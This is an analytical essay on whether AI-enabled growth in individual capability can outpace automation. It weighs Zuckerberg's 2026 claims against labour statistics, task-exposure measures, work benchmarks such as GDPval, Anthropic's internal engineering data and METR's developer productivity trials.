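# Automation versus individual capability growth: what decides the balance, and what labour statistics show about AI and jobs

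## The claim that people's capabilities may grow faster than automation

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects employment both by doing work in people's place and by enabling them to do more or better work. The first effect tends to reduce the number of people an employer needs, while the second can raise or lower that number, depending on whether customers want to buy the extra work. Economists and technology executives disagree about which effect will grow faster and how much companies and governments can control the outcome.

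On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published an optimistic essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Most of it is about who should control superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses human ability, but one passage discusses jobs. Zuckerberg writes that people fear automation will outpace the growth of individuals' capabilities, so that workers lose their jobs and then struggle while they learn new ones. But "there is no rule that AI must increase automation faster", and he thinks capabilities may well keep pace or pull ahead, in which case employment could hold up or even grow.

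Zuckerberg had developed this claim over the previous year. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short note of 30 July 2025, he contrasted his company's aim, a very capable AI agent for every person, with that of rivals who would direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work". The note does not forecast employment. In June 2026, in an interview with the media company Complex, *Mark Zuckerberg on AI's Job Impact, Government Regulation* (2026), he predicted more jobs if individuals' productivity outpaces automation. On 28 July the Wall Street Journal published a shorter forerunner of the August essay, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), in which he wrote that jobs may suffer if the balance leans towards automation, and that wide access to superintelligence would create more of them. In the August essay he added an appeal to statistics, along with arguments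 about scarce computing power and new occupations.

### The argument in six premises

1. AI raises two things at once: the amount of work that machines do, and the range of work that one person can do.
2. No rule makes automation grow faster than individual capability.
3. "Recent statistics" suggest that individual capability could match or outpace automation.
4. If it does, people will gain the ability to do many new things before their present jobs change.
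5. Employment will then hold steady, and may grow.
6. Which AI developers lead decides the outcome. If the leaders concentrate on automating knowledge work, the transition will be much harder; if everyone has "personal superintelligence" (Meta's name for very capable agents that individuals direct towards their own goals), the balance tips towards people.

Premise 2 is true, but because no rule favours either automation or capability growth, it doesn't show which is likely to be faster. The argument depends on the statistics in premise 3 to show that faster capability growth is likely and not just possible, and they are its only evidence about what is happening now.

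Zuckerberg gives several reasons to think that greater individual capability will lead to employment. He says people have "an infinite demand for new experiences". He notes that there were no app developers or social media creators a generation ago, and he expects one-person product studios and "personal biologists" to come next. He argues that because computing power is finite, it should be used for invention before it is used for existing jobs. He also expects that companies may shrink but that there will be more of them. Finally, he points out that 90% of people farmed before the industrial revolution. The farming example supports the idea that work as a whole survives new technology, but it is less reassuring for people in any particular occupation. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that farm productivity outgrew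 the demand for food by so much that farm employment collapsed. None of Zuckerberg's reasons bears on timing, which is all that premise 4 is about.

Zuckerberg makes his argument conditional in the jobs passage, but elsewhere in Meta's essay he predicts, without the condition, that new tools for starting businesses will bring "more employment over time rather than less". The condition also suits his company, since he describes Meta as the developer primarily focused on personal superintelligence.

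### The unnamed statistics

Zuckerberg gives no figure, source or link for the "recent statistics". In *Annotating Mark Zuckerberg's Latest Thought Leadership Essay*, Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, searched for them and found no support for the sentence, only two partial matches from June 2026. A report by the consultancy PwC, based on job advertisements, suggested that wages and employment were rising in jobs that AI could automate. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, based on payroll records, found that employment was falling in entry-level jobs of that kind. Heer thought, without being sure, that the PwC report was the closest match to Zuckerberg's argument, and suggested that the different data sources might explain part of the conflict. In *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)* (2026), Sam Illingworth checked the essay against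 published research and also found no statistics behind the sentence and no citations anywhere in the essay.

Zuckerberg's interviews provide little evidence. Quartz (2026) quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal in late July that "we have a lot of data points at this point", but the quotation doesn't identify any. He was more specific about infrastructure. According to Outlook Business, he told the same newspaper that work around AI had "net created a lot of jobs" because somebody has to build the data centres. Meta alone was running or building 32, and such sites need construction crews, electricians and cooling engineers. Those jobs are real, but they come from investment spending and would exist even if AI had made no individual more capable, so they cannot be evidence for premise 3.

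The same caution applies to Meta's layoffs, which Outlook Business mentions alongside his claim. Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026. Quartz reports that the company gave its AI spending as the reason, but a company that cuts staff to pay for data centres has not necessarily automated their work.

### One job, taken apart

Testing the premises requires more precise terms than the everyday senses of "capability" and "automation". A task is one piece of work within a job, such as entering an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The example below uses a bookkeeper who works 40 hours a week for a building supplier. The bookkeeper and the hours are invented, but the arithmetic matters for the argument.

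| Task | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entering invoices | 14 | 2 | AI does it; she checks the odd cases |
| Matching bank records to the ledger | 10 | 2 | AI does it; she checks the odd cases |
| Preparing month-end accounts | 6 | 3 | She does it with AI's help |
| Chasing late payers | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| Advising the owner on cash | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
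| Total | 40 | 17 | |

Automation means that AI does a task in a worker's place. Here AI has taken over nearly all of the invoices and the matching, which has cut 20 hours from the bookkeeper's week. Complementary use, which some authors call augmentation, means that a worker does a task with AI's help, as she does with the month-end accounts. This has also shortened her week, by three hours. A tool that helps a worker also reduces the labour needed for the same output, so AI can assist people without protecting their jobs.

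Individual capability is the range and quality of work that one person can do, with or without AI. Suppose the bookkeeper can now use AI to produce a cash-flow forecast, which the owner used to go without because outside accountants charged too much. Her capability has grown, at least while she has the AI, though she may not be able to make the forecast without it.

The bookkeeper now has 23 free hours a week. If the owner wants 23 hours of forecasts and similar work, her job stays full-time. If he wants only five, he may cut her to part-time or share her with a second shop that would otherwise have hired its own bookkeeper. Displacement is the loss of jobs because AI has automated tasks. It includes openings that would otherwise have existed, so the job the second shop never creates also counts. Tawil gives a starker example, in which four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers.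 Output per worker rises but employment falls, because the kiosks create too little new work to employ everyone they replace.

Zuckerberg's comparison lacks a common unit. Automation is measured in hours or tasks removed, whereas capability growth widens the range of things a person could do. One way to compare them is to convert both into hours of paid work, setting the 23 hours that automation removes against the hours of new work that customers will pay for. On this reading, "capability outpaces automation" already includes a claim about demand, and steady employment follows almost by definition. If capability means only what the bookkeeper could do, it can double while her job disappears, and premise 5 needs a further premise about what people will buy.

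It also matters whose capability grows. The owner of the building supplier can learn to use the same software and keep his own books in a couple of evenings a month. This makes him more capable, but the bookkeeper loses her job as a result. Zuckerberg welcomes roughly this kind of change. In Meta's essay, he describes people realising ideas "without having to raise money or build large teams". Smaller teams mean fewer jobs per company, so total employment depends on how many more companies there are. The bookkeeper might use the same tools to set up on her own and sell forecasts to ten shops. For Zuckerberg's prediction to hold, enough people would have to do something like this and find enough customers.

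### What labour statistics count

Most of the evidence on AI and jobs comes from household surveys, payroll records and job advertisements. In a household survey, such as the monthly one behind the US unemployment rate, interviewers ask a sample of people whether they worked, in what occupation and, if they did not, whether they looked for work. The survey covers the self-employed and the jobless, but it includes few people of a given age in a given occupation, so its estimates for, say, bookkeepers under 25 fluctuate from month to month. Payroll records list everyone whom a set of employers paid. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP run a dashboard that uses such records to follow 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations (Lichtenberg 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). But the records cover only the payroll company's customers, and someone who drops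 out of them may be unemployed, self-employed or working for a firm that uses a different payroll company. Job advertisements show the openings that employers publicise, often with the skills they want and the pay they offer. They give an early sign of changes in employers' plans, but they don't show whether anyone was hired, and employers fill many jobs without advertising.

The bookkeeper's case would look different in household surveys, payroll records and job advertisements. If the building supplier dismisses her, a household survey can find her unemployed and the payroll has one person fewer, but the advertisements don't change. If the second shop never hires anyone, there is one advertisement fewer, its payroll gains no one, and the survey may reach a jobless school-leaver without showing that the missing job was in bookkeeping. If she keeps her post and takes on the forecasts, all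 three sources may look the same as before, except that the next advertisement for a job like hers might ask for forecasting. None of the three measures capability, so they could show that employment held up in the jobs that AI can do, but not, on their own, that it held up because capabilities outgrew automation. That would also require other evidence, such as experiments on what workers can do with AI.

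These records also don't show whether AI did any of the work. Researchers fill the gap by ranking occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, counts five competing measures, according to Lichtenberg. Two are based on how people use the AI assistants Claude and Copilot, one on expert judgement, one on ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and one on mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok finds that the two usage-based measures give lower exposure estimates than the other three, and that the five differ most for the jobs people want to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Two studies of "exposed" workers may therefore cover different workers. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have adopted AI, but as Tawil notes, a yes or no doesn't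 show how, or how much, they use it.

### Where economists stand

The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (June 2026) asked 16 prominent economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, how AI would affect jobs. Half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to a count by the newsletter Platformer, excerpted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). So 11 of the 16 accept the weaker half of Zuckerberg's conclusion, that employment will hold, but only three accept the stronger half, that it will grow. They may not share his reasons, since an economist who expects companies to adopt AI slowly would also predict no net change. Confidence also seems to be low. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* describes a May poll that found US economists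 rather unsure.

On 13 July, a month after the newspaper's survey, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organisers and counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signers. The signers agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job displacement among the risks and higher living standards among the gains. They also say economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to steer AI towards complementing people. The statement does not forecast employment. Acemoglu signed it, although Lichtenberg calls him the field's most rigorous sceptic of AI productivity claims,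 and called for redirecting AI so that it works for workers. Like Zuckerberg, the signers think the direction of AI is open to choice, but they want incentives, guardrails and institutions to set it, while he thinks it depends on which developers lead.

Tawil, writing in April 2026, divides the wider debate into three camps, two of which are the alarmed and the patient. The alarmed expect AI to handle most of the tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, employers to adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs to appear. This camp includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The patient think that AI will keep failing at many long and complex tasks, that people will have to keep checking its work for errors, and that companies will need decades to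 reorganise around it, much as factories took more than forty years to make the most of electricity. The argument about reorganisation seems the strongest, because companies would still have to change how they work even if the models improved.

Optimists expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. They expect employers to rebuild jobs around the tasks that only people can do, customers to spend what they save on cheaper goods and services elsewhere, and new businesses to hire. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about unaided. Others, including Autor and Brynjolfsson, think it plausible but dependent on institutions. Zuckerberg is somewhere between the two groups because he thinks the outcome depends on the right companies winning.

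Zuckerberg also expects superintelligence within a few years, which is in tension with his claim that people's capabilities may grow faster than automation. Many of the more cautious optimists expect people to stay in work because AI will handle a long tail of tasks badly. Zuckerberg's view of the technology is closer to that of the alarmed camp. Tawil judges that the case for new jobs weakens if AI's capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because AI may then take on the new jobs as well.

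## How much work AI can do in people's place, and how fast that is growing

Claims that AI "can do" some share of a job often confuse the work AI could do, the work people give it, and the work employers no longer pay people to do. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimated that AI could do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but found that actual use of Claude covered only 33%. For programmers, who belong to that group, actual use covered 75% of tasks, the highest share for any occupation.

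Neither number is a forecast of how many programmers will lose their jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in every occupation up to 2034, and Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected growth was only 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of coverage. At that rate, an occupation with 75% coverage would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none. This is weak evidence about the future, because the Bureau's past projections have been only slightly more accurate than a simple extrapolation of old trends. Actual employment in the most exposed occupations as a group was still growing by 1.1% a year in the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

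### What AI could do

The usual measure of AI's potential comes from *GPTs Are GPTs*, a paper that Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues first circulated in 2023. It scores each task in O*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task scores 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, could by itself make the task at least twice as fast. It scores 0.5 if that speedup would require extra software built on top of the model, and 0 if even that wouldn't be enough. An occupation's exposure score is the average of its task scores.

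Because the score is based on speed, an occupation can score 100% and still need people for half its present hours. If AI halved the time for every task in a 40-hour job, 20 hours of human work would remain, and the employer might fill the other 20 with more of the same work.

Some high-scoring tasks also stay with people for reasons that have little to do with the model's abilities. Eloundou and colleagues give the top score to authorising drug refills and passing prescriptions to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory think that rating is reasonable, but they did not see Claude doing the task. They list legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to check the result among the possible limits on use. They also cite an earlier study of which jobs companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later employment in most of them had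 grown healthily.

The scores can also be too low, since they describe language models as of early 2023. About 3% of Claude use already falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0. That share is small, but it reflects actual use, and the models have improved a great deal since the ratings.

### What people use it for

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, based on samples of conversations. The company uses Claude to match the conversations to tasks and sort them by how the person and the AI worked together. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works through the task with Claude, or gets feedback on their own work.

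These labels describe conversations and don't measure changes in paid work. If someone has Claude translate a letter that they would never have paid a translator for, the conversation counts as automation, though no one has lost an hour's work. Augmentation can also reduce the hours an employer pays for, as with the bookkeeper's month-end accounts. So a majority for augmentation doesn't show that capability is outpacing automation in Zuckerberg's sense.

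The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds weaker employment among young workers in occupations where Claude use leans towards automation, but no clear pattern with the share of use labelled augmentation.

The split between augmentation and automation has moved less than one might expect, at least in ordinary chat. Anthropic's first report put it at 57% augmentation and 43% automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (February 2025). In September 2025 automation was the larger share. Anthropic suggested that Claude more often got things right the first time and that users had come to trust it with whole tasks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. By the January 2026 report, augmentation was again the larger share, at 52%, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

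Outside chat, companies can connect their own software directly to Claude, and Anthropic (2026) reported in the same January release that automated use remained dominant there. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) had earlier reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude delegated full tasks to it. In 2025 Anthropic also compared coding conversations in the chat product with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which carries out long chains of steps by itself. It classed 49% of the chat conversations and 79% of the agent sessions as automation.

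The newest release, Anthropic's June 2026 report, gives no overall split in its main text. It says that sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks, which chat transcripts no longer capture well. It also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in the chat product and in Cowork, its counterpart for office work. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the same task to Claude Code. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session took one human prompt. The remaining third arose because people used Claude Code for different tasks.

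The near-even split in chat probably understates how far overall use has shifted towards delegation. People are moving to products in which they delegate more, and a measure that tracks one product over time doesn't capture that change.

Massenkoff and McCrory use these usage data to calculate what they call observed exposure. They start with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rate as feasible (0.5 or 1) and keep those that appear often enough in work-related Claude use. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, then average across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time it takes.

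The bookkeeper from the previous section can show the arithmetic. The hours below are hers before AI, and the scores are invented but plausible.

| Task | Hours per week | Potential score | Weight for observed use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entering invoices | 14 | 1 | 1 (automated) |
| Matching bank records to the ledger | 10 | 0.5 | 0 (too little use) |
| Preparing month-end accounts | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 (augmentative) |
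| Chasing late payers | 6 | 1 | 0 (too little use) |
| Advising the owner on cash | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted share of 40 hours | | 70% | 42.5% |

Her potential score is 28 hours out of 40, and her observed exposure is 17 out of 40. Neither measures how many hours her employer will stop paying for. Her firm already uses AI to match bank records, but the index doesn't count this if the firm uses a rival's product or if few other bookkeepers use Claude for the same task.

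The two columns are also less comparable than they look. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) points out that a score of one half in the first column means the task needs extra software, while in the second it means a person and Claude did the task together. Observed exposure can't serve as an independent check on potential, because it counts only tasks that the older score already rates as feasible.

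Despite those reservations, the measure ranks occupations sensibly. Programmers come first and customer service representatives second, while data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, score zero.

### Whole pieces of paid work

Exposure scores depend on someone's reading of a task description. Another approach is to give AI paid work to do and judge the result. OpenAI's GDPval, the best-known test of this kind, covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 1,320 tasks, each ending in a real work product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a presentation. An expert in the field reads the task and ranks two unlabelled answers, one from a model and one from a human professional. The model's score is the share of comparisons it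 wins, often counting ties as well.

When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, its older model GPT-4o won or tied against professionals only 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%, well above parity.

More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs its own version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, with one weaker model fixed at 1600. On the standard Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that model means winning about 82% of their head-to-head comparisons. The ratings compare models only with each other, so they show that AI is getting better at the tasks but not how it now compares with people.

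GDPval tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. The model gets a complete brief and delivers its work once, and no client changes the request partway through. OpenAI accepts this criticism and says it wants later versions to include more interaction.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, is a harder test. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Because the agents date from 2025, the score is useful mainly as a baseline.

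Tests from November 2026 suggest that AI models still fall well short on demanding work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on specialist work in areas such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. They deliberately built the test at the edge of what models can do, so a low score was expected and is weak evidence about routine office work.

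The best models already match or beat professionals at producing a well-specified document, but they still often fail at projects that are long or that depend on knowing what the organisation really needs. Averaging these results into one number for "how good AI is at work" would hide that difference. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, which is one reason AI can take over many of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker.

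### What employers stop paying people to do

Researchers use the employment and hiring figures described earlier to estimate how much work employers have stopped paying people to do, but those figures also change for other reasons. Chopra (2026), in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, argues that such figures are bound to lag because the work inside a job changes long before the job title does. Across US states, Chopra found that unemployment, income per head and output each explained only about 5% of the variation in a broad measure of AI exposure.

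The argument about lags seems right, and the bookkeeper's case illustrates it. The comparison of states is weaker evidence for it than Chopra suggests, because a weak correlation could mean either that the statistics are missing a change or that exposure has so far had little effect on employment.

Asking employers directly avoids some of the delay. For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which is hard to see from outside.

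### Software engineering at Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company had put Claude's share of merged code for May at over 80%. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that misread this as a statement about 80% of the engineers. A company can automate nearly all of its code-writing and still employ more engineers than before.

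Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company from the inside and found that by August employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The engineers moved to directing and reviewing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

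People can't check all of this output by reading it. In engineering and research, a person would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output, and a week has only 168 hours, as Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. Employees have therefore begun to use agents to sort other agents' requests and review their work. Hochstein, a software engineer, also observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

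AI has now almost fully automated the task of writing code for the engineers, but it also lets them do more than they could before. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. They would have done the other 73% anyway.

Engineers still seem to get more out of Claude when they are more skilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. Claude therefore seems to complement people's work on the project as a whole, even where it writes all the code.

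Whether engineers keep their jobs depends on how much software their company wants. At Anthropic, commits (batches of code changes) per engineer rose about fivefold in the months after December 2025. The company could have maintained its December volume with roughly a fifth of its engineers, but it chose to produce far more. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that the company tripled in size within a year and that the number of technical jobs was still growing. A company with flat sales might have used the same tools to cut staff.

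Beginners did less well. Junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of technical employees, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. The smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that fewer juniors were hired, because if total technical hiring had tripled, 9% would be as many juniors as 27% was before. But openings for juniors dropped sharply after December, and in an April survey about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The lost openings count as displacement, even though the company was growing. Hiring managers now look for judgement and the ability to work independently, which beginners have had little chance to develop or show.

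There are good reasons to be cautious about this case. Commits and lines of code measure volume, and each line may be worth less when code is easy to produce. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters then produced much more code. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. It also says that engineers didn't adopt the tools at random times. Someone starting a big coding project has a reason to adopt an agent that week. Anthropic also sells the product, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing.

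Even so, the basic pattern is believable: AI took over the coding, experienced engineers became more productive, and the company wanted enough extra software to keep them all busy. The same change left few openings for people seeking a first job there.

### How fast this is moving

In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for Anthropic's June 2026 report, nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work tasks in twelve months. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them. The respondents are regular users of one product, and around 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, so their answers are a poor guide to what workers in general expect.

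Forecasters who follow the research closely now expect highly capable AI sooner than they did. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress a lot. Before this update, the author who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which would mean that each improvement helps produce the next one sooner.

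On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But, like Tawil's patient camp, they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

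The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Futures Project is mostly predicting what AI could do, while Kapoor and colleagues are mostly discussing its use and consequences. Both could be right if AI surpasses the experts in 2027 and most employers take another ten years to reorganise. The low scores on GDPx and on Epoch AI's own tasks fit the idea of a chasm. So does the gap between 94% potential and 33% use in computing, though that comparison dates from early 2026 and covers only Claude.

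Anthropic's experience counts against the view that AI will change workplaces slowly. Its engineers' daily work changed within months, and the company had reorganised much of its hiring by the spring. But it is a young company full of people who build AI and have every reason to use it, and an insurer or a hospital will not move that fast. The slower view faces a bigger problem if new companies can use AI agents from the start and take business from older ones, because the older companies' slowness would then no longer protect their employees. Anthropic's study raises the possibility of single founders earning billions with large numbers of agents, but so far this is speculation.

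How quickly automation spreads may matter more for jobs than how far it eventually goes. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy of 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only when growth exceeds anything in economic history. In the model, AI can automate a task, augment it or leave it unchanged, and it can also create new tasks. The reassuring results therefore depend partly on how much new work the model assumes people will get, and on whether they can do that work well enough to be paid for it.

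## How much more people can do with AI, and what they can still do without it

AI can increase what a person can do in three ways. It can help them do their present work faster or better, do work they couldn't do before, and learn skills they keep when they stop using it. A bookkeeper would gain in all three ways if AI helped her finish the month-end accounts in half the time and start producing cash-flow forecasts, and if after a year she could build a forecast in a spreadsheet without it.

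Zuckerberg's argument depends mainly on people being able to do a wider range of work, because he expects them to gain many new abilities before their present jobs change. Working faster isn't enough, because an employer who doesn't want more of the same work can buy fewer hours. In principle, people don't need to be able to do the work without AI, since someone who always has it can keep selling what they do with it. In practice, they still need to know enough to notice when the AI is wrong, and they can't charge much if they know nothing that its other users don't.

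Researchers have run large, careful studies of speed and several good trials of learning, but very few tests of whether people can now do work they couldn't do before.

### Faster and better at the same work

In *Generative AI at Work* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

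Most of the gain went to weaker and newer agents. The less skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour, and agents with two months in the job did as well with AI as agents with more than six months did without it. The most skilled hardly got faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, so those agents had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

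But novices don't always gain most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which an AI chatbot spoke to customers first and passed the interested ones to 40 human agents. The less skilled agents were left with harder cases and got slower, while the skilled agents gained. The review concludes that novices benefit more when AI helps them as they work, and experts benefit more when the work is divided between them and the AI. If people keep moving to products in which they delegate whole tasks, experts may gain more than the customer-support study suggests. That would fit Anthropic's finding that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the field.

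The best-known result for experienced programmers is that AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, which evaluates AI models, with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts had predicted larger savings. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

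The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew them well, and the AI tools date from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is probably the more lasting lesson, since most figures for the time AI saves come from asking people.

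METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become so reluctant to work without AI that it was hard to study them doing so. More of them refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Some ran several agents at once and found it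 hard to say how long each task had taken.

The missing people and tasks are probably those with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates, though nobody knows by how much. One reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that its author deliberately chose to favour large speedups.

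Despite their faults, the two experiments are rare evidence of how people's performance with AI changes over time. Zuckerberg's claim is about rates of growth, but most of the other studies measured how people performed at a single point in time, with models that are now old.

Workers' own reports suggest that a small group gets most of the benefit. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. Among the workers surveyed, 55% didn't use AI regularly for their work. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority, which is nearly the reverse of the customer-support result. One likely reason is that the software company gave its agents the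 assistant, novices included, while many other workers have to find and learn the tools themselves. The savings are also self-reported, and METR's developers couldn't tell whether they had become faster or slower.

Even an accurate measure of time saved can mislead, because faster work may let more mistakes through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker who checks an AI's draft until the errors she expects to catch no longer justify the time. Suppose an error takes 20 minutes to find on average, and she thinks the AI makes half as many errors as it really does. She stops checking about 14 minutes too early, so she looks faster. But the extra errors she misses do as much harm, on average, as losing 20 minutes of work, so each draft leaves her employer about six minutes worse off. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error and m is the factor by which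 she underestimates the AI's errors, the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m). The model doesn't show how many real workers behave like this, but it does show that a gain in speed is evidence of greater capability only if errors are measured too.

### Work that was out of reach

Experiments are badly suited to showing that AI lets people do new things. To measure a speedup, researchers need tasks that participants can also finish without AI, which rules out work they can do only with it. Some of METR's developers said they attempted different types of task once they had agents, but the experiment could only compare times on the tasks they submitted. A participant in the first trial, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, held back tasks that seemed too daunting or important to risk doing without AI.

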